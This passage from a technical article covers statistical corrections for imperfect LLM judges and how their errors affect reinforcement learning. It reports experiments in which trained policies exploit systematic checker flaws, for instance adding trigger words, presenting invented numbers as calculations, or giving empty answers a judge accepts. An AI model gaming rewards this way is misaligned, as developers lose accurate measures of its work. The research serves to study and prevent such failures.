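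With 10,000 critic labels and a calibration set of 80 unacceptable and 20 acceptable answers, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.00002, 0.00102 and 0.00018. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so running the critic on more answers would barely reduce it. The typical error is 4.7 points, which gives an interval of 20% plus or minus 9 points. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With that adjustment, the interval runs from 10% to 30%.

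In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, intervals of this kind contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's uncorrected pass rate almost never did. Lee and colleagues then tried the method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95–99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

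The variance formula also suggests how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels. When a critic is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/a − 1) · √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers to get rough error rates, then using this formula to allocate the remaining labels. For the running critic, the formula allocates 74 of every 100 labels to unacceptable answers and 26 to acceptable ones, compared with 80 and 20 in a random sample. Both splits estimate the base rate with almost the same precision in this case, so a random sample is good enough for that purpose, although it measures sensitivity poorly.

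### When people's labels alone are better

The developer could also have ignored the critic and used only the 100 human labels. People accepted 20 of those 100 answers, which gives a Wilson interval of 13% to 29%. In this case, adding 10,000 critic labels and correcting for the critic's errors gave a wider interval, from 10% to 30%.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the calibration set is large and drawn at random, the corrected estimate beats human labels alone only when

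b(1 − b) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

No base rate satisfies this unless q is at least about 0.854. At q = 0.90, the base rate must be between about 17% and 83%. According to the conference poster by Lee and colleagues, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to fall in the favorable region, although stronger judges came closer.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does poorly here because it uses the calibration set only to learn the error rates. It ignores the fact that people accepted 20% of a random sample, which is direct evidence about the base rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method that uses this evidence in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The developer takes the critic's average over the large set and adds the average gap between human and critic labels in the calibration set:

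b = (critic's pass rate on all answers) + (human pass rate − critic's pass rate, both on the calibration set)

In the example, this is 30% + (20% − 30%) = 20%. The method doesn't need a model of how the critic makes mistakes, and it also works for graded scores. It requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the answers in question.

A bad critic can still add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

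b = (human pass rate) + λ · (critic's pass rate on all answers − critic's pass rate on the calibration set)

The estimate starts from the human labels and uses the critic only to check whether the calibration sample was typical. If the critic accepted 34% of the calibration sample but 30% of all answers, the sample probably had slightly too many good answers. The method would then lower the human estimate by the 4-point difference times a weight. For the critic in the running example, the best weight is about 0.57, which lowers the estimate by about 2.3 points. For a useless critic the best weight is zero, so the human estimate doesn't change.

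The methods compare as follows for 10,000 critic labels and a random calibration set of 100. The margins use simple large-sample formulas.

| Method | Estimated base rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ± 7.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | ± 9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ± 7.1 points |
| The weighted version (PPI++) | 20% | ± 5.9 points |

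The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the three corrections generally rank in this order of precision. In large samples, the weighted version is at least as precise as the unweighted version, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the critic is imperfect.

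They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using two judges and three pairs of models. The calibration set was people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons, about 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes them almost uninformative, and 27 to 30 points with PPI++. By the usual formula, the same human votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so even the best correction showed no visible gain over using those votes alone. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

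### Planning the number of labels

The value of a critic for estimating an average depends on R², the squared correlation between its labels and people's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb: if the critic labels far more items than people do, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about R². For labels that only accept or reject,

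R² = J² · b(1 − b) / [a(1 − a)]

The critic in the running example has an R² of 0.43, so 57 human labels with the critic give about the same precision as 100 without it. This 43% reduction in labels depends heavily on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the reduction would be 56% at a base rate of 50% but only 8% at a base rate of 2%. These figures assume that the developer did not tune the critic on the same human labels.

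Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, builds a full study design on this relationship. Kim objects that developers usually collect human ratings to justify a judge and then discard them. In the proposed two-stage design, the judge rates all N items, and people rate a random subset in which each item has a known probability π of selection. A model predicts the human rating of every item from the judge's rating, and the estimate is the average of

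prediction + (human rating − prediction) / π

where the second part counts only for items that people rated. Dividing by π lets each rated item stand in for the unrated ones. Because the developer sets π, the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor. For simple accept-or-reject labels and a single value of π, the method is nearly the same as PPI++.

Suppose a study using only human ratings would need n* of them. Kim's variance formula for the two-stage design is

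1/n* ≈ (1/N) · [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

and solving for the number of human ratings, n = πN, gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. People need to rate 65 items if the judge rates 2,000, and about 93 if it rates only 400. The number never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge rates. With 10,000 labels from the running critic and the same n* of 200, people would have to label about 116 answers.

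R² has to be estimated from an earlier sample, and overestimating it leads to collecting too few human labels. If the example critic's R² were really 0.30, those 116 labels would be equivalent to about 165 labels instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

People can also rate more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Selecting items at the same rate from both groups would take about 101 ratings. In Kim's calculations, the saving from stratified sampling reaches 12.9% when the judge is much better on one group than the other, but is just over 2% when the gap is moderate.

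### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, and let A be the share of those answers on which the judge gives the true label. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then R² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels, however many items the judge labels. In other words, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best double the value of each human label.

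Suppose people would accept 900 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the running critic labels them all. It correctly rejects 85 of the 100 bad answers, but it also rejects 90 of the good ones. It agrees with people on 89.5% of the answers, just below the model's own 90% acceptance rate. More than half of its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection alone doesn't reliably show that an answer is bad. R² is 0.35, and the critic reduces the number of human labels needed by about a third.

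The proof covers binary judgments and reference labels, items drawn uniformly at random, and corrections that use only the labels and not the content of the prompts. Dorner and colleagues extend it to judges that give a score between 0 and 1, but only for prediction-powered inference. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A judge can make fewer mistakes than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model.

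In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best possible gain from judges that gave plain verdicts was nearly always below two, and often well below it, especially on MMLU. The exception was when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU.

Critics used in training often label the output of a smaller model, so the condition may not hold. In the running example, the critic agrees with people on 86% of answers and only 20% of answers are acceptable, so the theorem does not limit the savings to one half. The critic still saves only 43% of labels, because acceptable answers are fairly rare. The limit begins to apply as the policy improves and its share of acceptable answers approaches the critic's accuracy.

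### Averages and individual labels

All these methods correct an average. With them, the developer can estimate that about 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are acceptable. From the calibration set, the developer can also estimate that about 40% of the 3,000 accepted answers are bad, but not which ones. If the developer trains on all 3,000, the training set still contains the same 1,200 false positives.

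Applying the correction to each label separately doesn't help to find them. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the same ten points from every answer's reward, which leaves their order unchanged. A developer could replace each verdict with the probability that people would accept the answer, which is 60% for accepted answers and about 3% for rejected ones. But every accepted answer would get the same 60%, whether it was good or bad. (Some training methods use known error rates to adjust what the policy learns overall, but they don't identify the wrong labels either.)

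Finding individual mistakes requires more information about each answer, such as a second critic's verdict, a finer score or a human check. Labelling 100 random answers would reveal about 14 of the critic's 1,400 mistakes. People would have to check all 3,000 accepted answers to remove all 1,200 false positives. A corrected average can still show, before training, that a filter's precision is too low or that a stricter threshold would be worth the lost data.

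### When the calibration set does not match the target data

Each correction assumes that certain quantities measured on the calibration set are the same for the answers the critic will label. Rogan-Gladen assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same but allows the base rate to change. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between critic and human labels stays the same, which is usually false when the base rate changes.

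Suppose the developer calibrates the critic on the original answers and then applies it to a batch in which half of the answers are acceptable. If its error rates are unchanged, the critic accepts 52.5% of the batch. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.525 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 50%, the correct rate. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old gap of ten points and gives 42.5%. PPI++ with its old weight gives about 33%, because it starts from the old human pass rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, despite its larger variance.

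Its advantage disappears when the error rates themselves change. Suppose the critic's specificity is 0.95 on short answers and 0.75 on long ones, and the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, for an average of 0.85. If 90% of the new answers are long, the true specificity is 0.77. The critic then accepts 36.4% of answers at a base rate of 20%, and the old error rates turn this into an estimate of 29%. The size of such a mistake is roughly

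[(1 − b) · (rise in the false positive rate) + b · (rise in sensitivity)] / J

so the same change does more damage when the critic is weak.

Fiedler found a severe case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. By that key, Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B in biology. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49, so the correction made the error much larger. PPI++ with separate calibration data for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

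Checking whether J differs between the two sets of answers can reveal a problem, but Fiedler found that it can also miss one. In math, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models' true scores were 0.3 points apart. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows which feature changes the error rates can estimate them separately for each group, such as short and long answers, correct each group's pass rate and then average the results. This would fix the example above, but each group needs enough acceptable and unacceptable answers of its own, and the method doesn't correct for features the developer hasn't thought of. A new random calibration sample drawn from the target answers covers those too, though in reinforcement learning the developer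 would have to draw new samples as the policy changes.

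## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Developers usually pick the critic that agrees best with people, because they expect a more accurate critic to produce a better policy. How far this is true depends on the kind of mistakes the critic makes. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn, even a critic that agreed very closely with people before training can leave the policy unable to do its task.

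Most experiments on this question use arithmetic or programming tasks, where a program can check answers exactly. Researchers corrupt the program's verdicts in a known way, train a policy on the corrupted verdicts, and grade the policy with the original program. This measures the damage precisely, but the added errors are usually simpler than a real judge's.

### Random errors and J

Suppose the running critic's errors are random, so it accepts any acceptable answer with probability 0.90 and any unacceptable one with probability 0.15, regardless of the answer's other features. If it rewards acceptance with 1 and rejection with 0, an acceptable answer earns 0.90 on average and an unacceptable one 0.15. The difference, 0.75, is the critic's Youden index, J. With a perfect critic, the difference would be 1.

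Only the difference matters when training rewards answers relative to others for the same prompt, as *CogEvol*'s does. A common algorithm of this kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of the group from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. If a share b of the answers is acceptable, the average reward is 0.15 + J · b, and the average advantages are

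acceptable answer: J · (1 − b)

unacceptable answer: −J · b

A perfect critic gives the same expressions without the factor J. At a base rate of 20%, the imperfect critic gives advantages of +0.60 and −0.15, compared with +0.80 and −0.20 for a perfect critic. Training therefore pushes the policy in the right direction, but three quarters as strongly.

GRPO normally also divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gap between good and bad answers becomes J/σ. This equals the gap under a perfect critic multiplied by the correlation between the actual critic's labels and human labels. For the critic in the running example, the correlation is 0.65, the square root of the R² of 0.43 that determined how many human labels it could save.

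Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the share of a prompt's answers that are unacceptable. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, it is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero, and at exactly zero the policy drifts without learning. According to this analysis, random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. With a J of 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps.

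This conclusion fails when the developer penalises the policy for drifting from its starting model, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Under their formula, the best possible policy multiplies the starting odds of an acceptable answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the policy starts at 20% acceptable and β is 0.25, a perfect critic raises it to 93%, but the critic in the running example, with a J of 0.75, raises it only to 83%, however long training lasts. That critic's random errors have the same effect on the end point as making the penalty a third stronger. Rad and colleagues similarly find that, with GRPO and a penalty, the policy settles at a balance that depends on J.

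### Experiments with random errors

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used no penalty for drift. They checked each program by running tests, then flipped verdicts at random. Each run made two passes through 10,239 problems, and they did five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 new problems on the first attempt.

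| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

A higher J gave better results, and the policy got worse only when J was negative. The setting with a J of 0.7, which is close to the running critic, produced almost three quarters of the gain from exact verdicts. The runs with a positive J were still improving when training stopped, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

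At a J of 0.3, the critic with only false negatives beat the one with only false positives, 16.0% to 14.6%, a gap of about eight problems. Rad and colleagues' factor J/σ explains this order better than the result they connect it to, which concerns how quickly errors vanish late in training. That result favors a critic with no false negatives, which is the one that did worse. When only 13% of answers are right, the critic with only false negatives gives almost every answer a 0, so σ is small and J/σ is about 1.5. The critic with only false positives accepts 74% of answers, and its J/σ is about 0.7. In groups of eight, the size used here, the difference is smaller but has the same direction. If most answers were right, the order would reverse. So even when errors are random, whether false positives or false negatives do more harm can depend on how hard the prompts are.

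Plesner and colleagues studied errors that affect a whole group of answers at once. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple programming problems, where the reward was mostly the share of three tests that a program passed. With probability p, they inverted every test result for all the answers to a prompt, so J equals 1 − 2p. The table compares average scores late in training with the 0.890 that exact verdicts produced.

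| Groups inverted | J | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

They observed little loss up to 20%, although the interval includes a loss of almost three points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger.

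Inverting every verdict in a group is a mild error because it exactly reverses each answer's advantage, so a prompt that pushes the policy the wrong way once will usually push it the right way on later passes. Flipping verdicts separately for each answer scrambles the ranking within the group. At a 10% rate, which gives a J of 0.8 in both cases, separate flips lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though in only two runs, and whole-group inversions lowered it to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues show that the simple scaling by J holds only for small updates. GRPO caps how far a batch of answers can move the policy, and beyond that cap opposite pushes no longer cancel.

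The same study replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, against 0.900 with real tests. Each judge was used in only one training run. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs that the tests would have passed, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked early and then got worse, while the rewards from that judge kept rising. Random errors with a positive J should not cause such a decline.

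Some policies also tolerate random errors better than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

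Some of the apparent tolerance may come from what the model already knew. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same math test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first part of each. Other model families gained little or got worse. A good result after training on noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good enough, unless the developer also trains on random labels for comparison.

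### Errors that follow a pattern

The effect of a pattern in the critic's errors is easiest to see when the critic is used as a filter. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate the 3,000 answers accepted by the critic in the running example, has it write 10,000 new ones, and filters again. Suppose also that the policy reproduces the mix of acceptable and unacceptable answers it was trained on. If the critic's errors are random, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by 0.90/0.15 = 6, and the share of acceptable answers rises from 20% to 60%, then 90%, then 98%.

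Now suppose that the 1,200 false positives all share a trait, such as a confident tone, and that the critic always accepts bad answers with this trait and rejects all other bad answers. After the first round, 60% of the policy's answers are acceptable, as before, but the other 40% all have the trait. If the critic's false negatives are equally predictable, it accepts every answer in the second round, and the acceptable share stays at 60%. The two critics had the same confusion matrix on the original 10,000 answers.

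In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the prompt or answer, such as format or wording. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers it.

They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which the models initially got right about a fifth of the time, and built different errors into an exact checker. Accuracy on 500 new problems was as follows:

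| Verdicts used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word common in good solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
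| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors delay learning but leave final performance similar. Qwen3's results fit this description, but OLMo3 ended 13.5 points lower when half of its correct answers were rejected. Systematic false negatives did little harm in the setting shown, because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected.

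Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned a 1, so the answers in a group no longer differed in reward and the policy had nothing to learn from. When the checker accepted answers containing the word common in good solutions, the policy added the word, kept working mostly correctly and stopped improving for the same reason. When the checker accepted answers containing the other word, the policy adopted the method associated with that word and presented invented numbers as the output of a calculation.

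The analysis based on J does not allow for this collapse. A critic that makes only false positives accepts every right answer, so its sensitivity is 1 and its J can't fall below zero. According to the equation, such a critic might stop helping but could never make the policy worse. The equation treats all wrong answers alike, but here some wrong answers always earned a 1 and others always earned a 0, and the policy moved towards those that earned a 1.

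To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues ran 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of the model's answers before training. For each phrase, they calculated a conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would get from an exact checker. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same prompt.

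Phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative value led to a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to fade if they were rare. One phrase with a value of −0.14 appeared in 5.9% of answers, and the policy still reached 89%. Another, with a value of −0.13, appeared in 12.8%, and the policy ended at 2%. Before training, the second phrase's checker was at least 87% accurate, with a J of about 0.85. The running critic has an accuracy of 86% and a J of 0.75, so a developer choosing by either measure would have preferred the checker that led to the collapse.

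Fewer errors at the start can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses and restricted it to accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo3, probably because one-sided errors reward the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

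A very high error rate can also do surprisingly little harm. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all right answers failed at first and J was close to zero. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to add repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay, although few developers would want either habit. If a critic instead rejected every answer on some subject, the policy could not avoid rejection and would learn nothing about that subject.

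Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the critic. The word tied to a bad method did no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, because it never used the word. The critic also has to make the error consistently. When the same word triggered acceptance only half the time, the original models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. When it triggered acceptance 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal but did not fully collapse.

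These errors are artificial, but unmodified critics can cause similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten policies trained against a judge on math problems collapsed, mostly by giving empty answers that the judge accepted. Natural false positives can also be harmless. In another study, incomplete programming tests raised the reward during training by about eight points without changing performance on new problems, and the policy did not learn to exploit the tests over 800 steps.

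### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key causes a different systematic error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose keys were the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work had found such keys almost harmless, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Removing those left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

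A policy trained only on wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on a standard math test than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on harder competitions. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged over five tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

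A wrong key makes the checker reject the right answer and accept one wrong answer. Suppose the policy gets a question right 40% of the time and gives the key's wrong answer 30% of the time. On this question the checker's sensitivity is 0 and its false positive rate is 30/60 = 50%, so J is −0.5. The more often the policy already gives that wrong answer, the more often training rewards it. Average rewards in training were 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones.

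These findings seem to contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, who also gave the policy misleading rewards on some prompts. One difference is that Plesner's team drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so their effects partly cancelled. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys stayed the same through three passes and reinforced tendencies the model already had. The results also don't conflict at low error rates. Wrong answer keys on 10% of problems lowered the score by 1.5 points, well inside the interval for 10% noise in the programming experiment, though the tasks are different.

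Gupta and Joshi also attribute the contradiction to the type of error. They class such wrong keys as systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit, and report that these errors lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The policy can learn the wrong answer to one question, but unlike a trigger word, that answer brings no reward on other questions.

Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones. A critic that matched the original human labels perfectly would have caused the same loss.

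### Does a critic's accuracy predict the result?

*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for critics that compare an answer with a known correct one, provides the most direct support for choosing critics by accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The running critic's accuracy of 86% falls between these two levels.

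This comparison used different judges, and judges that differ in accuracy also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. If half of the benchmark's answers are right, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed training. The decline suggests that the weaker judges made systematic mistakes. Accuracy may have predicted the outcome partly because less accurate judges make more mistakes of this kind.

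In two other comparisons in the survey, the critic's accuracy was much less predictive of how good the trained policy was. The critic xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, but using it for rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Viswanathan and colleagues found that training with a judge that used a checklist produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on RewardBench.

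Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each one. The same starting model, with the same training settings, also served as the policy throughout. With no human judge available for every answer, they let each reward model in turn play the part of the true standard, which gave 90 pairs of a standard and an imperfect critic. They scored each outcome as

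(gain from training on the critic) / (gain from training on the standard)

with both gains measured by the standard.

The Spearman correlation between a critic's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 when the critic picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore a useful predictor, but critics with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. These reward models differed only in how many labels had been flipped, while real critics also differ in design and training data. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

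Accuracy also predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better when the preferred answer in each test pair was among the best available, probably because training moves the policy towards such answers. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of only about 0.15 with results on math prompts. For a fixed labelling budget, Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more answers per prompt.

Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the critic's scores are. Suppose two reward models rank three answers in the same, correct order. One scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the other 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both are 100% accurate, but the first barely tells the policy which answer to prefer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy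 writes to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times higher.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so a reward model could rank most pairs wrongly and still score one excellent answer far above the rest, and training would then move the policy towards that answer. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory, and that an imperfect reward model sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward. They also prove that a reward model's scores can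 have high variance on one policy's answers and low variance on another's, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, magnifies small differences between scores, but it can't create a difference when all the scores are the same. If a critic accepts 95% of answers regardless of the prompt, every answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 about 66% of the time. A critic's overall accuracy does not measure how often this happens.

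Accuracy seems good enough to separate very weak critics from very strong ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between critics a few points apart. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, for example, the less accurate of two reward models trained the better policy.

### Corrections that use known error rates

A developer who has measured a critic's error rates can try to correct the rewards during training. The simplest method, a backward correction, replaces each reward r with

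(r − false positive rate) / J

For the critic in the running example, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.15)/0.75 = 1.13 and a rejected one gets −0.20. Acceptable answers then average 0.90 × 1.13 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 and unacceptable ones average 0, the same as with a perfect critic.

This correction achieves less than it seems to. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, which leaves only the division by J. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the division by J, so developers have to apply the correction after this step. When J is the same for every prompt, the effect is close to raising the learning rate, as Egashira and colleagues point out about one such method. Dividing by J also multiplies the variance of the updates by 1/J², which is 1.8 for the running critic and 25 when J is 0.2.

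A forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which is 0.10 for the critic in the running example. The developer could give accepted answers a weight of 0.10 and rejected ones a weight of 0.10 − 1 = −0.90. The average weight is then 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0 for acceptable answers and −0.75, which is −J, for unacceptable ones. Training pushes the policy away from unacceptable answers with the usual strength, even though the developer never measured the false positive rate. To estimate the false negative rate during training, the developer can have a second model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

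Gupta and Joshi report that a forward correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. The gains were smaller with real critics, ranging from 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based checker and reaching 6.7 points in a study that estimated the error rates of reward models from a calibration set.

Both methods assume that one pair of error rates describes every answer. Zhu and Kang applied the forward correction, using the true error rates, to a training set with half its keys wrong, and it did not consistently improve results. On the database queries, policies trained with it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples, and one policy did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

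Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against exploitable errors, but the arithmetic suggests that neither would work well against them. If a feature guarantees acceptance, a bad answer with that feature still gets the highest available reward, which is 1.13 under the backward correction. The false positive rate also rises as the policy learns to use the feature, so the rate measured before training soon becomes too low.

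Adding some correct labels during training worked better. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checkers with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it every other step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Where no exact checker exists, those steps would need human labels or a much better critic.

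## Accuracy on the outputs that training produces

Developers usually measure a critic's accuracy before training, on outputs from the starting model or from a mixture of other models. During training, the critic labels whatever the policy writes at step 50 or step 500. Its accuracy on those outputs, called on-policy accuracy, can be much lower than its accuracy on the test set, even though the critic has not changed.

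During training, the policy's outputs stop resembling the test set. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, counted self-correction phrases in a small model's answers to competition math problems. The model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.9 per answer before training and 25.4 after training on rubric scores, probably because the scores rewarded visible effort such as rechecking. A test set drawn from the starting model would contain few answers with that much self-correction, so it could not be used to measure how well the critic grades them.

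The other reason is that training favors whatever the critic scores highly, which includes bad outputs that the critic overrates.

### How selection multiplies rare errors

Suppose that people would accept 20% of a policy's answers, as in the running example, but that the critic is much better than the one in that example. It gives acceptable answers 8 out of 10 and most unacceptable ones 3. Its only weakness is that it gives a 9 to unacceptable answers that contain something such as an invented reference, and these make up 2% of all answers. If the critic accepts every answer that scores 8 or more, it agrees with people on 98% of answers.

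Now suppose the developer generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If every prompt has the same mix of answers, then

P(the kept answer is overrated) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

P(the kept answer is acceptable) = 0.98ⁿ − 0.78ⁿ

| Answers per prompt | Kept answers the critic accepts | Kept answers people accept | Share of the critic's acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
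| 1 | 22% | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 63% | 55% | 12% |
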